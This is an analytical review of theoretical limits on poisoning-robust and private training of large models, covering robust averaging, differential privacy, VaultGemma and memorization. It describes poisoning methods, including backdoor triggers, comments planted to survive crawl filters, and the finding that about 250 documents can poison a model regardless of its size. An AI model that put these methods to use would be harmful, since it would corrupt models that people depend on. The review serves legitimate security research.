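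Karimireddy and colleagues showed how much disagreement can weaken existing defences. They trained a network on handwritten digits using 25 computers, five of them attackers. The attackers all copied the gradients of one honest computer, so nothing they sent looked false. The experiment compared honest computers that had similar data with honest computers that had different data.

| Method of combining gradients | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
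|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum (use the vector closest to its neighbours) | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median of each entry | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping (limit each vector's pull on a starting guess) | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Every method worked reasonably well when the computers had similar data, but when their data differed, Krum and the two medians did much worse than the ordinary average. These methods favoured typical gradients and so neglected information that only a few computers had. Centred clipping lost less than two percentage points, so not every defence failed when the data differed. The ordinary average did well against this attack, but a single attacker who sends an enormous vector can ruin it.

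*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) calls homogeneous data realistic when every computer may have access to the whole dataset. A company that divides training among its own machines is in this position. The guarantees then protect it from broken or hijacked machines, but not from false text in the shared dataset, because every honest machine would train on that text too.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider it dangerously unrealistic to assume that text from millions of people follows a single shared distribution. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) similarly argues that earlier guarantees are doubtful because a server can mistake an honest contributor with unusual data for an attacker.

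### What the trainer does not know

El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapted their theorem from *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), which studies computers that learn together without knowing which of the others are honest. The attackers know one another, can collude, and can see all the data and the training method. The trainer in the later theorem likewise cannot identify any of the poisoners, though it may know how many there are, and it has no data that it can trust.

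A little outside information can remove the limit. If the trainer could verify that the one Federer supporter was honest, the poisoner would have to be one of the nine Williams supporters, and the honest average would be exactly −7/9 whichever one it was. Karimireddy and colleagues also cite earlier defences that overcome disagreement when the server holds the entire training set.

For a large model, the trainer could verify a random sample of honest contributors and use only their data. If honest contributors' vectors have length Δ and point in random directions, the average of m of them is typically about Δ/√m from the average of them all. Verifying a million people would reduce this error to 0.1 per cent of Δ, the same as the theorem's limit for one poisoner per thousand. The theorem does not rule this out, though it would be expensive.

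El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend better certification of the people who supply data, ideally with one verifiable digital identity per person. Such identities would lower the share of poisoners by preventing one from posing as a thousand contributors. Real people could still lie, however, and the formula would not change.

The theorem also defines accuracy as closeness to the honest contributors' average, which may not be what a developer wants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call their assumptions too optimistic because authentic users also write hate speech and misinformation. A model that matched honest opinion perfectly would repeat common mistakes about vaccines. A developer who wants true statements can check them against medical evidence, and the theorem does not limit how well that can work.

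## Whether the limit on averaging carries over to training a large model

The theorem on averages is about a list of vectors, not a trained model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues connect the two with a *reduction*, an argument that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another.

### From training to averaging and back

Training minimises the sum of the contributors' losses. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a poisoner who can shift the average gradient can shift the training step. Secure averaging would therefore help to secure training, but it may not be necessary, because a trainer might protect the model in some other way.

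The argument for necessity uses a simple learning problem. Each contributor n holds a vector xₙ, the model is a single vector θ, and the contributor's loss is the squared distance between θ and xₙ. If three contributors hold 2, 3 and 7, the total loss is (θ − 2)² + (θ − 3)² + (θ − 7)², which is smallest at their average, θ = 4. Training this model therefore means computing an average. A method that secured every learning problem would have to secure this one too, and the theorem on averages limits how well any method can do that.

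No training method can beat the limit on every learning problem, but this leaves open whether one can beat it on predicting the next word, which may not be one of the hard problems. Similarly, no lossless compression program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, yet ordinary programs shrink English text to less than half its size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say only that training a large model "is unlikely to be easier than mean estimation", a judgement they do not prove.

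An earlier paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, contains a more exact result for n computers, f of them attackers, that learn together without a trusted server. In the averaging problem, each honest computer starts with a vector, and the honest computers must all finish with nearly the same vector. Its distance from the average of the honest starting vectors must be at most C times the largest distance between any two of them. In the learning problem, the honest computers must finish with nearly the same model, and the gradient of their average loss at that model must be no longer than about C·K, where K is the largest difference between two honest computers' gradients at the same parameter values.

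The paper proves that a method for either problem yields a method for the other with practically the same C. To learn with an averaging method, the computers apply it twice in each step, to their gradients and to their updated parameters, so that their copies of the model do not drift apart. To average with a learning method, they train on the squared-distance losses. If messages arrive promptly, C cannot be below f/(n − f), the same fraction as in the theorem on averages. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the limit doubles, and no method works once a third of the computers are attackers.

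This equivalence holds between guarantees that cover all sets of loss functions meeting a few general conditions. The lower limit on C still comes from the squared-distance problem, so the equivalence does not show whether language modelling is hard.

K can also be a poor measure of disagreement, because it is the largest difference over all possible parameter values, including those that training never reaches. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives a simple regression problem in which K is infinite. The model multiplies its input by θ. One contributor holds the input 1 with the answer 0, and another holds the input 0 with the answer 1. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the difference grows without limit as θ grows. A guarantee proportional to K is therefore uninformative for this problem, even though the contributors have no real conflict. The first contributor does best at θ = 0, and the second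 contributor's loss is the same for every θ.

### False data and false gradients

In the theorems on averages, an attacker can submit any vector. Someone who posts text online has less freedom, because the trainer computes the gradient from the text. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that in one setting this restriction makes almost no difference.

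In their setting, each contributor has a personal model, and there is also one shared model. Training minimises the contributors' losses on their own data plus a penalty for the distance between each personal model and the shared one. The theorem has two main premises:

- Each contributor's loss is *convex*, meaning that it never lies above the straight line between two of its points.
- A contributor who labels enough data consistently with some model gets that model back as a personal model, whatever the other contributors supply.

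Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy the second premise.

Suppose an attacker could bring the shared model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that settle down to a fixed value. The attacker can then get the same result with data alone:

1. Find a personal model whose pull on the shared model equals the final false gradient.
2. Draw ordinary inputs and label them with this false personal model.
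3. Supply enough of them for training to recover the false model, which then pulls the shared model as close to the target as the attacker likes.

In linear regression with a squared-distance penalty, one false example is enough. Its input must grow in proportion to the number of contributors, N, and its answer in proportion to N², so a simple outlier check could catch it. But roughly N² examples of ordinary size have the same effect.

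The limit on averaging therefore applies to data poisoning in this setting. If f of the N contributors are poisoners, no method can guarantee that the shared model lies closer to the average of the honest contributors' preferred models than f/(N − f) times the largest distance between two of those models. (This is twice the limit of fD/(2(N − f)) given earlier, because a guarantee proportional to the actual disagreement has to be exact when honest contributors agree.)

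In an experiment on MNIST, one attacker faced ten honest contributors with 6,000 digits each. The attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack took over the shared model when the penalty was the squared distance, but failed when the penalty was the plain distance, which limits each contributor's influence.

Neither premise holds for deep neural networks. Their losses are not convex, and swapping two neurons gives a different list of parameters that computes the same function, so there is no single preferred list to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the theory still covers the last layer of a network if the other layers are fixed. For the theory to apply there, the attacker must be able to produce inputs with any chosen internal representation. This case is relevant to adapting a finished model, but not to training a language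 model from scratch.

The second premise also implies that an honest contributor with enough data still gets an accurate personal model, however badly the attacker distorts the shared model. The attack harms people with little data, who depend on the shared model. The amount of data needed depends on what the attacker supplies, so an attacker can keep raising it by adding examples.

### Linear models with many parameters

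A theorem about a particular learning problem does not need the reduction. Hoang's result, for example, covers linear and logistic regression trained on H honest and P poisoned examples, with the geometric median or shortened gradients as the defense.

In linear regression, a poisoner can attack the geometric median by picking any target model, drawing random inputs that look like everyone else's, and labeling them with the target's predictions. The target fits these poisoned examples perfectly, so their gradients there are exactly zero. In high dimension, the honest gradients point in nearly perpendicular directions and mostly cancel out. Suppose each honest gradient is scaled to length 1. If their sum then has length at most P, the number of poisoned examples, the geometric median of all the gradients is zero and training stops at the target.

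With evenly spread inputs and d parameters, each of these honest vectors contributes about 0.8/√d in the direction of the true model. For a million honest examples and a million parameters, these contributions add up to about 800 and the random remainder has a length of about 1,000, so the whole sum has a length of about 1,280. About 1,280 poisoned examples, or 0.13 per cent of the data, are therefore enough to make training stop at any chosen target.

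Hoang's formal theorem is much narrower. Besides the evenly spread inputs and the 169H²/P² parameters already mentioned, it requires d to be at least 1,024 and at least 6,272 · d · ln d honest examples.

The attack then exists with a probability of at least 1 − 2/d. If P is 1 per cent of H, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters, and Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure when they learn from web data. But at that size the theorem requires about 150 billion honest examples and 1.5 billion poisoned ones. A variant for smaller datasets still requires about 76 billion honest examples when 1 per cent are poisoned. These numbers are large mostly because of the method of proof. The rough calculation above gives a threshold of about 0.64H²/P² for linear regression, or about 6,400 parameters at 1 per cent, if honest examples are plentiful.

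The theorem proves that training stays at the target if it gets there, but not that it gets there. In linear regression without noise, the true model is also a stopping point under the geometric median, because every honest gradient is zero there and honest examples outnumber poisoned ones. Where training ends depends on its starting point and the details of the attack.

Hoang's experiments are better evidence of actual damage. They used false gradients and two other defences, the median of each entry and the *trimmed mean*, which drops the P most extreme values of each entry before averaging. As the model used more of the available inputs, its error first fell and then rose, eventually above that of an untrained model. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned examples among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression. Simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing also got worse beyond a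 certain size when at most 1 per cent of the data were poisoned.

Hoang leaves open whether every defence fails in this way. The averaging rule by Allouah and colleagues does not fail, at least for linear regression without noise. Suppose the inputs follow a standard bell curve and the current model is a distance r from the true one. The average honest gradient then has length r, and the honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most 1.41r in any direction. With 1 per cent poisoners, the rule's error is at most about 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.29r. A full step using the estimated gradient therefore brings the model to within 0.29r of the truth, and repeated steps bring it arbitrarily close. The number of parameters does not matter if there are enough honest examples. The rule is too slow to use on large datasets, but it shows that this weakness comes from particular defences, not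 from large linear models in general.

For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument that the threshold rises in proportion to the number of possible labels. Hoang expects it to be higher still in practice because a neural network's gradients are not evenly spread. If the trainer groups the data by contributor, the threshold may also rise in proportion to the number of examples each person supplies. Hoang's advice that models in hostile settings should not exceed billions of parameters depends on this informal extension of the theorem.

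*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) also analyses linear regression directly, but for a backdoor attack. The attacker takes some of the examples labelled −1, adds a fixed signal to their inputs and changes their labels to +1. The paper derives how the model responds to new inputs that carry the signal, and shows that the model's gradient lines up with the signal.

### When one model can fit everyone

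Karimireddy and colleagues prove a limit on training that resembles the theorem on averages. If a share δ of the contributors are attackers and the honest gradients can have a variance of up to ζ², the squared length of the final honest gradient is, in the worst case, at least a constant times δζ². Longer training does not lower this bound.

Karimireddy and colleagues then show that the limit disappears under a different assumption about disagreement, namely that the variance of the honest gradients is at most B² times the squared length of their average. The average gradient is zero at the best model, so every honest contributor's gradient must be zero there too. This can happen when the model has enough parameters to fit everyone's data. They prove that if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c depends on the averaging rule, training reaches a point where the average honest gradient is zero, despite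 the attackers. The honest gradients shrink together as training proceeds, which makes false vectors easier to notice.

This result is a problem for *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, which combines memorization with disagreement. If a model reproduces every honest example perfectly, the honest gradients no longer differ at the end of training. A large model can fit both the Federer supporters and the Williams supporters if the preceding text always shows which group is writing.

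If the same words precede both answers, no model can predict both with certainty. When contributors are evenly split, the best prediction is 50 per cent for each player. Half of the contributors' gradients then push the score for Federer up by 0.5, and the other half push it down by 0.5, however many parameters the model has. Memorization therefore weakens the premise of disagreement only where different words precede the two answers. Karimireddy and colleagues claim that their condition typically holds in realistic settings, but this is doubtful for sentences such as "my name is".

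*Robust Distributed Learning* covers both cases by limiting the variance of the honest gradients to

G² + B² · (length of the average honest gradient)²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B measures how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. This condition holds for ordinary least-squares regression, whereas a single limit on disagreement for all parameter values does not. The paper proves that no method can give a useful guarantee for all problems of this kind unless the share of attackers is below 1/(2 + B²).

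| B² | Share of attackers must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 98 | 1% |
| 998 | 0.1% |

Even below this share, the loss can exceed its minimum by at least

G²/(8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

where f of the n contributors are attackers and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. With 1,000 contributors and a B² of 8, the second factor is about 0.001 for one attacker and 0.1 for 50 attackers. If G is zero, this lower limit is zero as well.

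In the proof, most honest contributors hardly care about some parameter. A small group knows its correct value, and an equal number of attackers claim a different one. The trainer cannot tell the two groups apart, even though the attackers are a small minority overall.

Rare facts put a language model in a similar position. Suppose each of h honest contributors knows one fact, m of them know each fact, and the model has a separate parameter for each fact. The model can fit everyone, so G is zero. But only m contributors have a gradient for each fact, so B² is h/m − 1. Substituting this into the limit on the share of attackers shows that the number of attackers, f, must be less than m. With a million honest contributors and ten who know each fact, ten attackers are enough to violate this condition. Counting votes gives the same result, because ten people who state a fact correctly would only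 tie with ten who state it falsely.

Memorization therefore removes the otherwise unavoidable error when context distinguishes the answers, but it does not protect knowledge that only a few people supply. That lack of protection is a stronger reason for concern than the distance between two large groups of tennis fans, though the concern applies to rare facts, not to the model's overall accuracy.

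A poisoner can also write falsehoods about a topic that no honest contributor mentions. The model's resulting false answers do not increase the honest contributors' loss, so they do not count as damage in any of these theorems. Karimireddy and colleagues exclude such attacks and describe backdoors aimed at rare data as an open problem.

Worst-case limits can also make training look more fragile than it is. In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning*, seven honest computers each held one distinct data point for a regression problem, and three others were attackers. A robust training method succeeded against four well-known attacks. Earlier theory could not explain this because its measure of disagreement had no upper limit for such problems.

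### Distance between parameters and loss of accuracy

The theorem on averages measures damage as a distance between vectors, and Farhadkhani and colleagues' limit measures it as a distance between lists of parameters. This distance translates directly into loss in the squared-distance problem, but it may not in a neural network.

A tiny network that multiplies its input by v and then by u returns the input unchanged both when u = v = 1 and when u = v = −1. These two lists of parameters are 2.8 apart, so two contributors who agree perfectly could appear to disagree. The average of the two lists is u = v = 0, which gives a network that always returns zero, so a trainer who recovered the honest average exactly would have a useless model. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* acknowledges that averaging good models is safe only when the losses are convex.

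Comparing gradients at the same parameter values avoids this false disagreement, but a small gradient does not guarantee an accurate model. For example, the gradient is zero at u = v = 0, because changing either number alone leaves the output at zero. Guarantees for neural networks usually cover only the size of the gradient. *Robust Distributed Learning* states its lower limit in terms of the loss, but proves it for strongly convex problems, which have a single best model.

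Distance in parameter space can also understate the damage. A change that is tiny relative to the whole of a trillion-parameter model may be concentrated in the few parameters that determine one answer, and a change in one answer hardly affects the average loss.

### Context and whose answer is wanted

A single average gives the same answer to everyone, whereas a language model's answer depends on the text before it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that people can often identify the author of a message from its content and style, which they take as a sign of how much contributors differ. But a model can use the same clues to work out which answer fits. After a page of praise for Federer's backhand, "Federer" is the right continuation even if most people prefer Williams, so the model does not have to compromise between the two groups.

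Separating contexts makes disagreement between groups matter less, but it also leaves each group with fewer honest members to outweigh a poisoner. One poisoner among 1,000 contributors can cause an error of about 0.1 per cent of Δ, the greatest length a vector may have. If only 20 of those contributors write about a minor player and the poisoner is one of them, the limit for that topic is 1/19 of Δ, or about 5 per cent.

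A poisoner can also imitate a context. Anyone can write a false claim about vaccines in the style of a medical journal, and a model that relies on style may repeat it when asked a medical question. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue for training only on cryptographically signed data, which would let the trainer check that a text came from the journal.

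## The same argument for privacy

A model that memorizes its training data can repeat a poisoner's falsehoods and can also reveal what an honest person wrote. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore discuss privacy alongside poisoning. Privacy and resistance to poisoning both require that no single contributor change the model much, and in both cases the argument goes from training to averaging. Privacy requires more in one respect, because the trainer must also hide the influence of every honest contributor.

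### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that removing one unit of data barely changes the distribution of trained models. The training method must involve chance, so that the same data can lead to different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one unit. For every set X of possible models, the method must satisfy

P(D leads to a model in X) ≤ e^ε · P(D′ leads to a model in X) + δ

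Here ε is the *privacy budget*, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Suppose an email contains a six-digit door code, and a model trained without that email would print the code with a probability of one in a million, the same as a random guess. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, adding the email to the training data can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million.

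The formula limits a lone poisoner in the same way, since one unit of data can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most e^ε. For k units the factor is e^(kε), so the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoners grows.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a unit. Under *user-level* privacy, the unit is everything one person contributed. Under document-level privacy it is one document, and under sequence-level privacy it is one stretch of text. If the door code appears in five emails and each email is a separate unit with ε = 2, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the guarantee allows the model to print the code up to 2.2 per cent of the time.

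El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that learning from people who agree is intuitively private, because removing one of many similar people hardly affects the best model. Such agreement isn't enough for the formal privacy guarantee, which has to hold for every possible dataset. An exact average never satisfies this guarantee, because removing one unusual vector always changes the result.

### Why hiding one person costs more in high dimension

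Suppose a billion people each answer a trillion yes-or-no questions at random, scored +1 for yes and −1 for no, and someone publishes the exact average answer to each question. To find out whether Anna took part, an attacker who knows her answers multiplies each one by the published average for that question and adds up the products.

If Anna took part, her own answers add 10^12/10^9 = 1,000 to this score. Chance moves it by only about 32 in either direction, so the score reveals that she took part. To hide this, the publisher has to make the score vary randomly by about 1,000, which requires adding random noise of about 0.001 to each of the trillion averages. The squared errors then add up to 10^12 × 0.001², or a million.

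No cleverer method does much better in the worst case. Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, start from a known limit for questions of this kind and extend it to other sets of vectors. In the version that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use, N contributors each hold a vector of d numbers with length at most Δ. For any private estimate of the average, some set of vectors makes the expected squared error at least about

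dΔ²/N²

up to logarithms of d and a factor that depends on ε and δ. (The printed theorem divides by the fourth power of ln 2d, which is about 640,000 for d = 10^12. That division is unnecessary when the vectors may lie anywhere in a ball, as Kattis and Nikolov also show. The printed privacy factor should be squared.)

The dimension d matters for privacy in a way that it did not for poisoning. One contributor can shift an average by only about Δ/N, however many parameters the model has. But the shift could be in any direction, so the noise that hides it has to cover all d directions, which makes the noise vector about √d times as long as noise in a single direction.

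El-Mhamdi and colleagues then assume, as they did for poisoning, that Δ grows as √d. The bound becomes d²/N², so they conclude that accuracy requires far fewer parameters than users. They consider that clearly impossible for models with trillions of parameters.

### A million or a millionth

With d = 10^12, Δ² = d and N = 10^9, the leading term is 10^6, which is one millionth of Δ². The error has a length of 1,000, while a contributor's vector can have a length of a million.

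Relative to Δ, the error is √d/N, ignoring the privacy factor. Accuracy then requires the number of users to be well above √d rather than d, and a billion users is well above a √d of one million. The absolute error matters only if something outside the problem limits the tolerable error, as when the entries are published statistics in fixed units and their squared errors must total less than 1. A gradient has no natural unit in which to set such a limit.

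As with poisoning, an error that is a small share of Δ can still be serious if the contributors' vectors mostly cancel out. If a billion vectors of length one million point in random directions, their average has a length of only about 32, and an error of 1,000 is about 30 times as large. So the pessimistic conclusion can be right when contributors disagree in this way, but the number of parameters alone does not establish it.

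For plain averaging, the small relative error is attainable. The *Gaussian mechanism* adds bell-curve noise to each entry of the average, and Kattis and Nikolov show that it comes within a constant factor of the best possible error for a ball. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10^(−10), the noise in this example has a length of about 3,700, or 0.37 per cent of Δ. (When users are so few that the formula exceeds Δ, a trainer can ignore the data and answer zero, which is perfectly private and never wrong by more than Δ.)

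Training repeats the averaging thousands of times, and each repetition uses up some of the privacy budget. A small lower bound for a single average therefore does not prove that anyone can train an accurate private model.

### When most directions hardly matter

The usual private training method, *DP-SGD*, caps the length of each unit's gradient at every training step and adds Gaussian noise to the average. Older theory for convex losses predicted that, in the worst case, the resulting loss would exceed its minimum by an amount proportional to √d/(εN). Yet researchers had used private training to adapt large pretrained models to new tasks with little loss of accuracy.

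In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain how both can be true. Noise moves the model in all d directions, but this does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the gradients lie entirely within r directions, r replaces d in the formula. For a model with a trillion parameters and gradients in only 100 directions, the formula would use 100 instead of a trillion.

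Their theorem also covers gradients that reach into every direction, provided that most of the reach is slight. Let G_k be the greatest length that a gradient can have outside the k most important directions. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as k^(−c) for some c above ½, the excess loss is at most a constant times

G₀ · D · (√ln(1/δ)/(εN))^(2c/(1 + 2c))

where G₀ limits the length of a whole gradient and D is the distance from the starting model to the best one. The number of parameters has disappeared. With c = 1, a billion users and the same ε and δ as before, the last factor is about two millionths. The matching factor in the older bound is 0.24 per cent for a trillion parameters.

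This does not contradict the bound on averaging, where the gradients can point anywhere and no small set of directions dominates. Li and colleagues measured gradients while adapting pretrained language models and found that a few directions accounted for most of the gradients' length. This suggests that the theory applies to adaptation, although the theorem assumes convex losses, which these models don't have. The finding is weaker evidence about training from scratch, when a model still has to learn grammar, facts and much else, probably along many more directions.

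### What private training from scratch has achieved

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues at Google directly measured how much performance language models lose when trained with differential privacy. They trained models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, then predicted how best to use a given amount of computing, data and privacy budget. They assumed that each person contributes one sequence of text.

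The best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. Private training also favours enormous batches, because averaging more gradients at once reduces the noise. More computing eventually stops helping, which happens at about 10^20 operations and 114 million parameters with data from 100 million people and ε = 1.

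For a model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, a generous ε of about 10 and 10^23 operations. Both examples have roughly one parameter per person. This ratio is much closer to El-Mhamdi and colleagues' rule than the formula √d/N would imply, though it is a coincidence of two settings, not a law. A model above the best size may also be no better than one at that size, rather than useless. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds at a trillion parameters, more than a thousand times the size of the largest model in the study.

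Google then used a revised version of these laws to train VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). The model has a billion parameters and was trained on the same 13 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) as the larger Gemma 2 model. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, each averaging about 518,000 sequences. In total the model processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule for ordinary training is 20.

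The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
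| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma about level with ordinary models from five years earlier, which slightly overstates its performance on HellaSwag. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, as one would expect, because the method limits the influence of each sequence and few sequences mention any given obscure fact.

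VaultGemma also shows that a model can lose accuracy even when the lower bound on error is small. Its dataset contains about 12.7 billion sequences, many more than the model has parameters. The formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives an error of about a hundred-thousandth of Δ for one private average over all of them. But the model lost a good deal of accuracy because its training needed 100,000 noisy averages over much smaller batches.

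No larger successor seems to have appeared. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has privately adapted models with several billion parameters but lists only VaultGemma as privately pretrained. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Attention has moved towards *fine-tuning*, or adapting a finished model with a smaller dataset. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) offers companies a way to protect the data they use for fine-tuning. Such a guarantee leaves the original training data unprotected, an objection El-Mhamdi and colleagues had raised to earlier work of this kind.

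### Whether protecting a sequence is enough

VaultGemma's guarantee covers pretraining, so that objection does not apply to it, but another does. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that protecting each piece of data separately is not enough, because people repeat themselves. They note that with ε = 3, a secret repeated five times can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^15, or over 3 million. They accept that more careful accounting gives better figures, but argue that the protection still weakens quickly with repetition.

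VaultGemma's smaller ε and fairly long sequences help, but its dataset still contains repetition. The sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Seven copies give a factor of e^14, about 1.2 million. The permitted probability for the six-digit door code is then above 1, so the simple calculation gives no useful bound.

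This gap in the guarantee does not show that VaultGemma leaks data, and Google's tests detected no memorization in the model. The developers also accept much of the criticism. In *VaultGemma*, the announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call user-level privacy the better choice where data can be clearly matched to users. Web text often can't be matched this way, though the verified identities that El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend as a defense against poisoning would help.

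User-level protection would probably reduce accuracy by more than the gap in the table, which comes from a weaker kind of privacy. McKenna and colleagues' predictions depend on the number of people, not the number of sequences. If 100 million people had written VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences, the relevant amount of data would shrink by a factor of 127.

Even user-level privacy protects only what a person contributed. Parents write about their children, a careless employee can leak a company's plans, and rumours about a celebrity spread through thousands of accounts. Removing one person's own texts leaves all of this in place. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge the same limit for sequences, since VaultGemma will generally be able to provide a fact that many of them contain. This applies to private facts, such as somebody's illness, as well as public ones, such as the capital of France.

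## Whether today's language models fit the premises

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' case against large models rests on three premises: the training text comes from unvetted contributors, the models memorize it, and the contributors disagree with one another. Studies from 2025 and 2026 largely confirm the first premise and contradict the second for most text. The third is plausible, but few studies have directly measured how much honest contributors' gradients differ in a current model.

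### Where the text comes from

Companies rarely publish what their leading models learn from, so the best evidence comes from open training sets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. Social media was the main source for PaLM. These sets rely mainly on Common Crawl instead, but most of the writers are still unverified.

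Developers filter these pages before training. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into archived copies of web pages to see how much planted text would get through. About 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section. Of the planted comments, 72 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. So about 4 per cent of comments planted on suitable pages would reach the training set.

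The filters also discard most honest text, which weakens the protection. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, so filtering lowered the planted comments' share relative to honest ones by only about a quarter. The limit on averaging depends on the share of poisoners among the remaining contributors, and a filter that removes honest and false text at similar rates hardly changes that share. Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

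The filters are applied to each page as a whole, even when several people wrote it. Graf and colleagues suggest using *provenance*, or where a text came from, by filtering comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Provenance also matters for the averaging defences described earlier, because a trainer who wants to limit each person's influence on the gradient has to know which pages share an author. This is seldom clear from a crawl.

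A developer could avoid the open web by using text with a known licence. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text in *The Common Pile v0.1*. If all of it were English prose, it would be over a trillion words at about six bytes a word, about 300 times the length of the English Wikipedia. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument that developers lack alternatives to unfiltered user data is therefore weaker than it was in 2022.

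However, an open licence lets people copy a document but doesn't verify who wrote it or whether it is true. Wikipedia is openly licensed, and almost anyone can edit it. Respectable books can be wrong too. For example, El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual once listed homosexuality as a mental illness.

### How much models memorize

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training it on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored something about them. Small GPT-type models, with up to 20 million parameters, stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised this only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

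Using other methods, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels.

Even the highest of these estimates is far too low for a typical model to memorize its training set. Morris and colleagues consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 29 billion bits, or about 2 bits per thousand tokens. A good language model needs a few bits to encode each token, so the model in this example has room for roughly a thousandth of its training text. A larger model has more room, but developers usually train it on more text as well.

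When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they stored less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

Language models trained in this way therefore don't satisfy El-Mhamdi and colleagues' premise that the best accuracy comes from memorizing the whole training set. They also don't fit the noise in their data, so the law of robustness doesn't apply to them.

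These results describe the average passage, in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues also carefully removed duplicates, because repetition makes memorization much more likely. A poisoner can repeat a message many times, and a simple rule such as "after this phrase, do that" takes up very little of a model's capacity. A model far too small to memorize its training set can therefore still learn a poisoner's message or rule.

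### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much planted text it takes to poison a language model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of each. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase but behave normally otherwise.

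At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

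In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Large models then look safer, because even 0.1 per cent of a huge training set is more text than most attackers can plant. But if the number of planted documents needed stays constant, a larger training set is easier to attack, because it draws on more sources where someone can plant them.

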